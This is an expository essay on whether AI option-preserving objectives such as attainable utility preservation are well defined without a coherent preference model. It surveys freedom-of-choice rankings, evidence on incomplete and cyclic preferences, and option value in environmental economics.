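# Whether keeping options open is well defined without a coherent preference model

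## What an option-preserving objective is meant to avoid

An option-preserving objective is meant to keep an AI system from closing off things that it, or the people around it, could still do. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives because nobody knows how to write down everything people want, and because a system that follows a partly wrong instruction can do irreversible damage.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designers have made a mistake in its instructions. If the mistake only sends the robot to the wrong place, the designers can correct the instructions and little is lost. But if the robot smashes an expensive machine, correcting the instructions won't restore it, and the robot can no longer use it to make what the corrected instructions call for. The paper models this as a repeated game in which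 the designers state a goal, the robot works out the best behaviour for that goal, and the designers revise the goal after seeing the result. The robot's performance over all the rounds is judged by the goal the designers should have given it at the start.

The robot cannot protect that correct goal directly, since nobody has stated it yet. But serious damage tends to set back many goals at once. The expensive machine can make several kinds of widget, so breaking it hinders every plan that involves any of them, and spilled paint hinders every plan that needs a clean floor. A robot that stays able to serve a wide range of goals will therefore often stay able to serve the right one, "even without knowing anything about it". Turner and colleagues used this idea to build attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises a robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

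Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who worked on a closely related method, described the hope on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a general rule such as "have little impact" might be easier to state and might still rule out catastrophes. She doubted, though, that designers could leave values out altogether. One example, which she credited to Stuart Armstrong and had some reservations about, is a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Probably nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but somebody does if it was special, so a designer who wants the robot to treat the two spills differently has to include some information about what people care about.

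So "without stating what people want" needs sharpening before anyone can say whether an objective achieves it.

### The basic tools

Most of the AI proposals describe the world as a set of states, each a full description of how things stand at one moment. In every state the robot can take some actions, and each action leads to a new state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and designers use it to express a goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.996$, the default setting in Turner and colleagues' experiments, a reward 100 steps away keeps about two thirds of its value, while at $\gamma = 0.9$ it keeps less than a ten-thousandth.

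The optimal value of a state $s$ under a reward function $R$ is then

$$V^*_R(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the largest discounted total that any policy $\pi$ could be expected to collect, starting from $s$. Turner and colleagues call this quantity attainable utility. It measures what the robot could get under $R$ whether or not the robot is pursuing $R$, which is what makes it useful for measuring lost opportunities: a smashed press lowers it for every reward function that pays for pressed parts.

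In economics and philosophy, an option is an outcome or course of action that an agent could still bring about, and a menu (or opportunity set) is the set of options open to an agent at a given moment, from which the agent will choose one. A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines completeness to mean that, for any two outcomes, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. When there are finitely many outcomes, any such ordering has a utility function $u$, with $u(A) > u(B)$ exactly when the agent prefers A to B.

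If we know only the order of preferences, the numbers 1, 2, 3 represent it as well as 1, 50, 51. For the differences between the numbers to mean something, we also need to know preferences between gambles. Even then, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Given a utility function $u$, the usual way to value a menu $M$ is by the utility of its best option, $\max_{x\in M}u(x)$, which economists call indirect utility. Adding an option that the person would never pick does not change this value.

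### Wants that fit no single ordering

A coherent preference model describes what a person actually wants with a single preference ordering or utility function. A person's wants may fail to fit such a model in two well-known ways.

The first is incompleteness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding the two as equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small bonus on one side would decide the choice, and it plainly might not. A utility function cannot represent this, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

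Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for incompleteness in more mundane choices. Their subjects compared gambles that paid out according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and could answer that they did not know which they preferred. The experimenters used each subject's answers to estimate their preferences, then based payment on the choice this estimate predicted for a question the subject never saw, so subjects had little reason to make up an answer. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they did not know, but only in about 3% of comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, the share rose to 76%. When the experimenters repeated the questions and required a choice, 95% of subjects reversed at least one strict preference they had stated. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the reversals as incompleteness that people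 had not noticed in themselves, but allow that some may be plain error, so the 39% is firmer evidence of incompleteness.

The other failure is a cycle of preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports a subject who repeatedly faced three lotteries: $400 with probability 0.41, $425 with probability 0.38, and $450 with probability 0.35. The subject chose the $400 lottery over the $425 lottery in 65% of trials, the $425 over the $450 in 90%, and the $450 over the $400 in 60%.

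Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to test whether the cycle is just noise from careless choices. People decide slowly and make most of their errors when they are close to indifferent, so errors tend to be slow. If a person picked X more often than Y within every possible time limit, then no model in which errors average out to zero and harder choices take longer can attribute to that person a hidden preference for Y. The subject above meets this condition on all three pairs. In two datasets, of 60 and 30 people, the average participant violated transitivity in 19% and 14%, respectively, of the possible cycles in which the method could settle every pair.

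For simple choices about money, a utility function is a decent approximation of what people want. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants produced no cycle when comparing ways to split a budget. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 people who divided money among three assets at many different prices. Only 20 of them chose in a way perfectly consistent with any well-behaved utility function, but at least 68% came within a tenth of their budget of doing so. These experiments don't show how far the approximation carries over to emigration, or to other choices with several incommensurable things at stake. If a person's preferences do form a cycle among three options, a menu of those three has no best option for them, so its indirect utility is undefined.

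### Four kinds of information

A designer who cannot count on a coherent preference model may still have something to go on. Suppose the factory robot has two routes to its goal. One wrecks the press, after which the owners can still sell painted panels or plain panels. The other wrecks the paint line, after which they can sell brackets, hinges or plain panels. Suppose also that what the owners want depends on which order comes in:

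| | Painted panels | Brackets | Hinges | Plain panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility if the order is for panels | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Utility if the order is for hardware | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The most a designer could ask for is the owners' actual utility function. If the order is certain to be for panels, the robot should wreck the press, because that leaves a best option worth 9 rather than 5. But a robot with this much information doesn't need to keep options open, since it could protect the paint line and ignore the rest.

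Less demanding is a probability distribution over candidate utility functions, that is, over the several functions the owners might turn out to have. The natural rule is to value each menu by its expected indirect utility,

$$\sum_i p_i \max_{x\in M}u_i(x).$$

With even odds, wrecking the press leaves an average utility of (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and wrecking the paint line leaves (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, so it is better to wreck the press. Doubling every number in the hardware row wouldn't change any choice that owner would make, including choices between gambles. But it would change the averages to 7.5 and 8.5, making it better to wreck the paint line. So the designer needs to specify not only the probabilities but also how much a unit of utility in one row is worth in the other, and observing either kind of owner's choices can't reveal that.

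Assistance games, a well-known approach to AI alignment, start from this kind of uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists their principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this requires a true utility function to exist and to be identifiable. The evidence on incomplete and cyclic preferences gives some support to the doubt that such a function exists.

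Without probabilities or a common scale, the designer has only a set of candidates and must compare menus under each one separately. One menu is at least as good as another when its best option is at least as good under every candidate. This rule can't rank the press against the paint line, because the candidates disagree. It does reject a third route that wrecks both, since that leaves only plain panels, worth 1 under either candidate. Doubling all the values under one candidate doesn't change these results. The rule can therefore reject gratuitous damage, but it leaves real trade-offs unsettled.

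A set of candidate utility functions can represent a person whose wants are definite but unknown to the designer, or one whose wants are unsettled. Nielsen and Rigotti describe a model of the second case, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which a person prefers one gamble to another only when every utility function in the set agrees.

Finally, a designer might use no utility functions, only a list of distinct options and a way to measure it. The simplest measure is a count. Wrecking the paint line leaves three products and wrecking the press leaves two, so counting favours saving the press. But if brackets and hinges are both listed as "pressed parts", the count is two against two, and if each of five panel colours is listed separately, it is three against six. Counting therefore needs a rule for individuating options, which decides whether two descriptions name the same option.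 Krakovna made much the same point about AI, arguing that human preferences can enter an impact measure through the designers' choice of how to represent the world, or through the weights they put on different reachable options. So a bare list requires the least information about people, but it is not obviously the easiest input to supply.

Proposals combine these elements and sometimes add others. Heitzig and Potham use possible human goals instead of actual ones, and define a goal as a set of states that someone might want the world to be in. They also need a model of how people would behave given each goal, because an option is worth less if the person would bungle it or never notice it.

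### Three meanings of "presupposes preferences"

People who say that a measure of options presupposes preferences may be making any of three claims, and they can easily argue for one and think they have established another.

One claim is that somebody has to supply facts about what people want before the calculation can start. In the example of the bucket of water, whether the spill counts as a loss depends on whether anyone cared about the water, and the designer has to find that out and build it in. Counting the factory's products doesn't require this step, at least once the list is fixed.

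Another claim is that the finished ranking of menus matches one that some collection of utility functions would produce, whether or not anyone used them to produce it. This is true of ranking menus by the number of products on them. If each product has one imaginary customer, who values it at 1 and everything else at 0, then the value of the best option on a menu, added up over all the customers, equals the number of products on it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a much wider class of rankings, in which a menu is at least as good as any part of it and two menus combined may be strictly better than either. Someone unsure whether they will want fish or steak tonight can prefer a menu with both to a menu with only one. For someone who already knows, the combined menu is worth only as much as the better of the two. The fact that a ranking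 can be rewritten in terms of utility functions is not enough to show where it came from.

The remaining claim is that the only reason to care about the ranking is that somebody might want the options. Turner and colleagues give this kind of reason for sparing the machine: the correct goal, once the designers state it, may call for the machine. If nobody could ever want anything the machine makes, that argument would give no reason to protect it. But there may be other reasons to value a menu. The economist Klaus Nehring distinguishes uncertainty about one's future preferences from an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice. A woman who is certain she will never leave her home town may still object to a law that forbids her to leave. Her objection also expresses a preference, but for having the choice rather than for moving away.

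The three claims are separate even in the simplest case. Counting needs no preferences as input, and anyone can rewrite the count using imaginary customers. Whether there is any reason to care about the count is a different question. A proposal for keeping options open has to address all three.

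## Comparing sets of options without any preferences

If one menu contains everything on another, we can say that it offers at least as much without knowing what anyone wants. Economists call this rule set inclusion. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, describe the requirement as uncontroversial and expect any sensible ranking of freedom to satisfy it.

Set inclusion makes sense as a rule when people choose for themselves and can pass over options they don't want. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist James Foster (2010) imagines a mortal enemy choosing from your menu instead. Each added option then gives the enemy another way to hurt you, and the safest menu is the one whose worst option is least bad.

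Comparing menus by inclusion settles very few real cases. Suppose a town is deciding whether to dam its river. Without the dam, people can fish for salmon and farm the valley floor. With it, they lose both, but they can irrigate the hills, run a mill on the power and sail on the reservoir. Neither menu contains the other, so inclusion can't rank them. Most career choices are similar, since spending years training as a surgeon makes it possible to practise surgery but rules out becoming a concert musician.

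Ten options make 1,023 possible menus, and inclusion ranks only about 11% of the pairs of menus. With twenty options, it ranks fewer than 1%. Inclusion can rule out pure waste, such as the factory robot's route that wrecks both the press and the paint line, but not much else.

### Three axioms that force counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed how little it takes to fill all these gaps at once. Start with a finite list of options and a ranking of menus, where $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, $A \succ B$ that it offers more, and $A \sim B$ that the two offer the same. The ranking must be transitive, but it may leave pairs of menus unranked. Pattanaik and Xu impose three axioms on it, given here under Foster's names:

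- *Simple anonymity*: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any two options. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- *Simple strict monotonicity*: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$ for any two different options. Having a choice beats having none.
- *Simple independence*: if $x$ is on neither $A$ nor $B$, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A\cup\{x\} \succsim B\cup\{x\}$. Adding the same option to both menus, or taking it away from both, leaves their ranking alone.

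Only one ranking satisfies all three: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A$ has at least as many options as $B$.

Foster's proof begins by extending the axioms to menus of any size. In the valley example, anonymity gives {fish} $\sim$ {irrigate}. Adding farming to both gives {fish, farm} $\sim$ {irrigate, farm}, by independence. Anonymity also gives {farm} $\sim$ {sail}, and adding irrigation to both gives {irrigate, farm} $\sim$ {irrigate, sail}. By transitivity, then, {fish, farm} $\sim$ {irrigate, sail}. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size rank equally. A similar argument shows that a menu always offers strictly more than any smaller menu it contains.

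We can now compare any two menus $A$ and $B$ by size. If $A$ has at least as many options as $B$, some part $C$ of $A$ is the same size as $B$. Then $A \succsim C$ because $A$ contains $C$, and $C \sim B$ because they are the same size, so $A \succsim B$. If $A$ has fewer options, some part $C$ of $B$ is the same size as $A$. Then $B \succ C \sim A$, so $B$ offers more. In the valley, the dam ranks higher because it has three options rather than two, and the comparison uses no information about salmon or mills.

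No axiom explicitly requires every pair of menus to be comparable, but together the axioms imply it. Foster weakened them to find out what the result depends on.

Relaxing strict monotonicity, so that a second option may leave freedom unchanged, allows only one more ranking, the trivial one on which all menus are equal. Foster then drops half of independence as well, so that adding an option to both menus must preserve their ranking but removing one need not. The only rankings that meet these weaker conditions count options, either without limit or up to some ceiling beyond which more options make no difference. With a ceiling of two, the town is equally free with or without the dam.

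Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom. Replacing it changes the result far more than weakening the other axioms does. Suppose one-option menus are instead ranked by a person's preference ordering, and a menu at least as good as each of two others must also be at least as good as the two combined. Together with the weakened axioms, these conditions give indirect utility, which ranks menus only by their best option.

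Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their summary and do not recommend it. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. If three plausible axioms lead to so crude a rule, at least one of them must be rejected, and much of the later literature is a dispute over which.

### What a count leaves out

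The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores their quality. Counting ranks a menu of three options that a person finds wonderful equal to a menu of three that the same person finds dismal, and a fourth dismal option would put the dismal menu ahead. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013), in *On Revealed Diversity*, quote Sen's conclusion that effective freedom "cannot be dissociated from our preferences".

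Cote (2021) has a decent reply in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, which argues that two people with no choice are equally unfree, even if one is stuck with something much nicer. On this view, the quality of a person's options affects how valuable their freedom is but not how much they have. That may well be right about the word "freedom", but it is less help to someone deciding which options to protect, who presumably wants to know how valuable each set of options is.

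Charles Taylor makes a different objection in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), which is that counting options ignores how much they matter. Traffic lights stop nearly everyone in a city several times a day, while a ban on public worship stops fewer people, less often. Taylor gives a mock defence of communist Albania as a free country because it had hardly any traffic lights, even though it had abolished religion. If we count the acts that each restriction prevents, traffic lights may well restrict freedom more, and Taylor takes this to show that we never judged freedom by counting acts. On his view, an option adds to freedom by letting people pursue a further purpose, and it adds more when the purpose matters more, so someone has to judge which purposes matter.

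Near-duplicate options are a problem even for people who want to compare menus without considering quality or importance. In Pattanaik and Xu's own example, as van Hees retells it, anonymity implies that being able to travel only by train gives as much freedom as being able to travel only by blue car. Independence then implies that adding a red car to both menus keeps them equal, so {train, red car} gives as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. Most people would say that the train and the car offer more choice.

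Pattanaik and Xu therefore blamed independence, whereas Foster blames anonymity. Foster keeps the half of independence about adding options and calls it unambiguous, but the transport example needs only that half. His argument shows that anonymity is mainly responsible for the result for someone who already accepts that similarity is irrelevant. Giving up anonymity allows a ranking to reflect how good the options are, while giving up independence allows it to reflect how they relate to each other.

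Near-duplicates raise a more general problem of how to decide what counts as a single option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* lists how to individuate, count and weight a person's available actions among the theoretical problems of measuring overall freedom. Cote describes a driver who puts an arm out of the window and thereby signals a turn. On the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of action, these are two acts because they have different properties, while on Donald Davidson's they are one bodily movement under two descriptions. If every description counts as a separate act, there may be no end to the acts a person can perform, and counting them would be meaningless.

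Pattanaik and Xu's theorem can't help here, because it applies only once somebody has drawn up the list. Splitting one entry into several can reverse a count, as it did with the factory's panel colours, and it upsets anonymity too. A town that can only fish has one option, and is exactly as free as a town that can only sail. But if the town clerk lists "fish the spring run", "fish the autumn run" and "fish for trout" separately, the fishing town has three options, and is freer. (The same difficulty comes back when a designer draws random goals over a list of states and some of the states are duplicates.)

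### Repairs by similarity and diversity

The obvious fix is to count kinds of options instead of individual options. Van Hees describes a later proposal by Pattanaik and Xu that does this. Someone first decides whether each pair of options is similar. The method then divides each menu into as few groups of similar options as possible and ranks menus by the number of groups. The red and blue cars fall into one group and the train into another, which gives the intended answer.

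This rule adds a judgement of whether each pair of options is similar, but a yes-or-no judgement is too coarse. If a blue train is dissimilar both to a red bus and to a glass of red wine, the rule ranks {blue train, red bus} and {blue train, red wine} as offering equal freedom. When no two options are similar, the rule reduces to counting options.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the ranges that menus span. To measure a range, someone has to decide which dimensions count and what scale to use on each. Van Hees tests the idea on the opinions a person may voice, arranged from left to right. On this measure, people who may express only the two extremes have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. A country that bans only far-right opinions would have less freedom of speech than one that permits only the extremes. Klemisch-Ahlert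 accepted the first result because extreme opinions are, on this view, the main determinant of freedom of speech, but that is a substantive claim about speech that seems hard to derive from geometry.

A more careful approach would give an option more weight the more it differs from those already on the menu. Van Hees tried this by weakening independence so that degrees of difference could affect the ranking, but this led to contradictions.

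One of them needs only four holidays in Greece, lasting one, two, three and four weeks. A new holiday's distance from a menu is its distance from the nearest holiday already there. By anonymity, {1} and {4} rank equally. The three-week holiday is two weeks away from {1} but only one week away from {4}, so adding it to both makes {1, 3} offer more than {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest member of either menu, so adding it benefits both equally, and {1, 2, 3} offers more than {2, 3, 4}.

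But we could have added the two-week holiday before the three-week one. Then {2, 4} offers more than {1, 2}, by the same reasoning, and {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}.

Using the farthest holiday instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees attributes the problem to both methods using a new option's distance from only one member of the menu. He points to other theories of diversity, including one by Nehring and Clemens Puppe, that start from different assumptions and yield consistent rankings. So diversity can be defined consistently, but the definition needs a rule for combining distances as well as a table of pairwise distances.

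Van Hees also shows that plain counting can satisfy his distance-sensitive axioms only if every option is equally unlike every other. By those standards, a person who counts options has already made an implausible judgement about similarity.

Puppe and Xu instead count only "essential" options, meaning those whose removal would reduce the freedom a menu offers. To compare two menus, they pool the options, find which are essential in the pool, and see which menu supplied more of them. This requires an extra judgement about which options are essential. That judgement can draw on possible preferences, for example by calling an option essential when some reasonable preference ordering ranks it best.

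The rule can also produce a cycle. Suppose that three broken-down cars are worth having only when there is no working car. The rule then ranks the three wrecks above a bicycle and a boat, by three essential options to two. It ranks the bicycle and the boat above the working car, by two to one. But it ranks the working car above the wrecks, by one to zero, because none of the wrecks is essential in that comparison. Puppe and Xu show that the rule is transitive only in very restricted circumstances, and they suggest that ranking menus takes more information than the rule uses.

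Gaballo and Savaglio abandon preference-free diversity and measure what people actually pick. They count a society's choices as more diverse when its members spread out over more options. One of their measures is Shannon entropy, a standard index of how evenly a population is spread over categories. If three people out of four choose the same thing, the entropy is about 0.81 bits, and if they split two and two it is 1 bit. A dismal option that nobody picks adds nothing, which answers Sen, but the approach requires the preferences of everyone in the population, and the measure changes if their tastes do. *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity* (Peragine and Romero-Medina, 2001) similarly combines the diversity of options with the chooser's own preferences.

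### Carter's defence and his physical measure

The political philosopher Ian Carter, whose case Cote sets out in detail, thinks that freedom can be measured without reference to preferences, and that it is worth measuring. Carter holds that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that we have reasons to want it beyond our reasons for wanting the freedom to do particular things. Similarly, people can sensibly want more money before they have any idea what they will buy.

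One of Carter's arguments concerns a prisoner who is suddenly released and is overjoyed at being free to do things, without necessarily having any particular one in mind. Another is that our aims change, so it makes sense to keep a good deal of freedom for aims we don't yet have. The second argument doesn't depend on any particular preference, but it does depend on our having future preferences for the options to serve. The prisoner's joy seems to depend on them less.

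Carter also answers Taylor by building on an argument from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. If religious freedom matters because worship is important to people, then that importance is already a reason to protect it. Calculating a person's total freedom, with worship weighted heavily, gives no further reason. Carter thinks total freedom does matter, so he needs a way to calculate it that doesn't weight options by their importance.

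He starts from a formula due to Hillel Steiner, on which a person's freedom is

$$\frac{F}{F+U},$$

where $F$ is the number of actions that nobody prevents the person from performing and $U$ the number that somebody does. To make the actions countable, Carter adopts Davidson's view that every act is a bodily movement. He then weights each movement by the region of space and time that it and its foreseeable consequences would take up. If clapping your hands would start an avalanche and clapping mine wouldn't, your clap counts for more. Where the consequences of two acts overlap, Carter counts the shared region once, so firing the same shot with the left hand or the right hand adds little. And he divides space and time into small cells, to keep the number of possible movements finite.

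Carter also uses overlap to deal with near-duplicates. Someone who can choose among 21 brands of detergent has barely more freedom than someone who can choose among 7, because washing clothes with one brand is much the same as washing them with another.

Cote replies that options can be similar with little overlap in space, or different with a lot of it. In an Italian city where the only affordable restaurants serve pizza or pasta, the pizzerias are on different streets and have different tables, so eating at one hardly overlaps with eating at another. Eating at a Thai restaurant may overlap more with eating at the Korean restaurant next door, yet those two offer a more varied choice. And a person at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess with almost the same movements in almost the same place.

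Cote also questions the formula. Steiner justifies it on the grounds that freedom should rise with the number of actions open to a person and fall with the number that others prevent. $F-U$ and $F/(1+U)$ also meet those conditions, and they can rank people differently. If one person has ten available actions and another has a hundred, and nobody prevents either from doing anything, Steiner's formula gives both a score of 1, while both alternatives give them scores of 10 and 100.

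The physical measure doesn't require knowing what anyone wants, but it depends on assuming that freedom consists of physical extent and on choosing one formula among several. Taylor's example may still be a problem for it, because driving across a junction takes up much more space than saying a prayer.

A separate question is whether having a choice is valuable for its own sake. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it isn't, because if it were, five conditions ought to hold, and they can't all be true. In his running example, rational people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without it, but all of them would rather get it for free.

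Adding "buy" and "skip" to a menu that already has "free" should not improve the choice, since no rational person would take either over "free". The menu with all three should offer at least as good a choice as {buy, skip}, because it contains both options. And {buy, skip} should offer a better choice than {buy} alone, because a rational person might choose either. By transitivity, {free} offers a better choice than {buy}. But {free} and {buy} each contain only one option, so neither offers any choice, which contradicts that ranking.

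Gustafsson argues only against the intrinsic value of choice. Carter's position is broader, since something can have non-specific value purely as a means, as money does. Someone who believes choice has intrinsic value could also avoid Gustafsson's conclusion by rejecting one of the conditions behind it. For example, anyone who ranks menus by counting their options already rejects the condition that options no rational person would choose add no value.

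### How people rank menus

In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States. The participants read about two men who each needed a minor operation and four days in hospital. Each man's insurance plan offered a choice of one to three hospitals, and each hospital had percentage scores for staff and comfort. Across 15 pairs of plans, the participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better, all things considered.

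Many answers about freedom followed the axioms, though anonymity had only modest support. In one case, two men each had a single hospital, one scoring 80 on both measures and the other 60 on both. 55% of participants said the two men were equally free, and 42% said the man with the better hospital had more freedom.

Most participants said that adding an option increased freedom. When the added hospital was almost identical to the two already on offer, 73% said so, compared with 75% when it was clearly different. That difference is surprisingly small if similarity matters as much as the philosophers suppose. But hospitals with similar scores are still separate hospitals, and the survey listed them separately, so participants never had to decide what counted as one option. Even when the added hospital was very bad, with scores of 20 and 30, 55% said it increased freedom.

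Ferreira and colleagues then matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules:

| Rules based mainly on | Which man has more freedom? | Which plan is better overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 68% | 16% |
| Best option | 11% | 37% |
| A range of possible preferences | 3% | 16% |
| Other considerations | 18% | 31% |

Plain counting was the most common single rule for judging freedom, at 38%, and the people assigned to it departed from it in only about 1.5 of the 15 comparisons. Judgements of the better plan were less consistent, averaging about 4.5 departures across all participants. The results were similar in all ten countries.

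The split is clearest where quantity and quality conflict. When one man could choose among three mediocre hospitals and another had a single excellent one, 69% said the first man had more freedom, and 73% said the second had the better plan. So counting options describes fairly well how people use the word "freedom", but not which menu they would recommend.

Participants still gave some weight to freedom in their recommendations. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases where a participant thought one plan offered more freedom but the other's best hospital was at least as good. Participants preferred the plan with more freedom in 48% of those cases, and 85% of the people who faced such a case preferred it at least once. A wish to stay flexible could explain this when the extra hospital was better on one of the two scores, but not when it was worse on both. But after the dreadful hospital was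 added to one of the plans, only 25% of participants thought that plan was better, while 28% preferred the plan without it.

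## Comparing sets of options by possible preferences

An option that a person never chooses may still have been worth keeping, because they didn't know at the time whether they would want it. This gives even people who don't care about choice for its own sake a reason to value larger menus. It also suggests ranking menus by how well each would satisfy the preferences a person might turn out to have.

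Economists first worked the idea out for parks and wilderness. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod used the term "option value" for what people would pay to keep something available, such as a park they might never visit. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, then developed a version for irreversible decisions.

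### Waiting to decide about a forest

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland, which is worth 6, or leave it standing. The standing forest will turn out to be worth 10 if it contains a valuable plant and 0 if it doesn't, with equal chances. The government can't restore the forest after clearing it, but if it leaves the forest standing this year, it can still clear it next year.

If the government has to decide today, it clears the forest, because clearing is worth 6 and keeping the forest is worth 5 on average. If it can wait for a survey of the plants, it will keep the forest when that is worth 10 and clear it otherwise, which gives an average of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The option to decide later is therefore worth 2, assuming that waiting loses nothing. If a year's delay meant losing crops worth 1, waiting would still be better, by 7 to 6, but if the lost crops were worth more than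 2, the government should clear the forest at once.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, sets out a model of this kind. It defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, here 8 − 6. The difference of 2 is what the government gains from a better way of deciding, not an extra benefit of the forest like its timber or its plants. Waiting gains nothing without the survey, because the gain depends on learning something in the meantime.

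The result also depends on how far apart the possible values are. In each row below, the standing forest is worth 5 on average and farmland is worth 6:

| Possible values of the standing forest | Value of waiting | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 or 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 5.9 or 4.1 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the government would clear the forest whatever the survey found, so it has no use for the survey. Spread matters only if it is wide enough to change the decision.

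If $V$ is the uncertain value of the forest and $D$ the value of farmland, the option is worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V,D)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[V],D).$$

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) show in *Option Value* that this kind of quantity is never negative, because a person who learns something new can always act as they would have without it. Their proof doesn't require the person to dislike risk.

Fisher and Hanemann also worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of maize, from the mountains of Jalisco in Mexico, that breeders might turn into a perennial crop. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit, with a best case of $6.8 billion. The expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. The option to decide later was still worth $0.33 billion, because preservation had a small chance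 of bringing a very large benefit.

A positive option value doesn't always make it right to wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes a project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Someone who waits to learn the payoff will go ahead only if it is 4, so waiting is worth 1.5 on average before allowing for the delay. Waiting is still better if the delay reduces this value by 10%, to 1.35, but not if the delay reduces it by 40%, to 0.9.

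Traeger defines quasi-option value by comparing waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, which gives 0.45 in one case and 0.3 in the other. Another measure, from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, counts only what waiting adds to the best plan without it, which gives 0.35 and 0 in the same two cases. Both measures give 2 for the forest. But a decision-maker who waited whenever Traeger's measure was positive would sometimes wait too long.

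### Not knowing what people will want

The same calculation applies when the uncertainty is about people's preferences rather than the forest's plants. Suppose everyone knows what is in the forest, but the next generation may love forests and value this one at 10, or not care and value it at 0. The 10 and the 0 now come from two candidate utility functions. To find out whether the option is worth 2, 0.5 or nothing, the government has to decide how strongly each possible generation would feel about the forest compared with farmland, which it can't learn from a plant survey.

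In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) studied how uncertainty about future preferences should affect the use of a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. In their model, people's tastes change at an unknown date, and the utility they get from consuming the oil is multiplied by a number above or below 1. For example, it might rise or fall by half with equal probability. If the average multiplier is 1, the best plan is exactly the same as if tastes were never going to change, so the possibility that future users will value oil more does not justify saving more of it.

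The reason is similar to that in the last row of the table. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the best way to use up the remaining oil, so learning the new tastes wouldn't change anyone's plan, and future oil matters as much on average as before. In this model, uncertainty justifies saving more only if tastes are expected to grow stronger on average. When people also value the stock itself, as they might with a forest, Beltratti and colleagues find that uncertainty can justify conserving more or less.

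The benefit of keeping several options also depends on whether their values rise and fall together, and it is greatest when the situations that make one option bad make another good. Suppose a town can keep two sites but will eventually use only one, and each will be worth 10 or 0 with equal chances. If their values are independent, the better site is worth 7.5 on average. If both are always worth the same, the second site adds nothing and the average is 5. If one is worth 10 exactly when the other is worth 0, the better site is always worth 10. *Species Preservation and Biodiversity Value* reports a similar pattern in a conservation model, where a pool of species is worth less when their values are positively correlated.

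### Comparisons that hold for every candidate

People may not yet know which preferences they will have when they choose. Foster proposes a way to rank sets of options in this situation without probabilities or a common scale of utility.

We start with a set of candidate preference orderings. Menu $A$ offers at least as much *effective freedom* as menu $B$ if, under every ordering, the best option in $A$ is at least as good as the best option in $B$. It offers strictly more if $A$'s best option is also strictly better under at least one ordering. A menu's best option can differ between orderings. We used this rule to reject the factory robot's route through both the press and the paint line.

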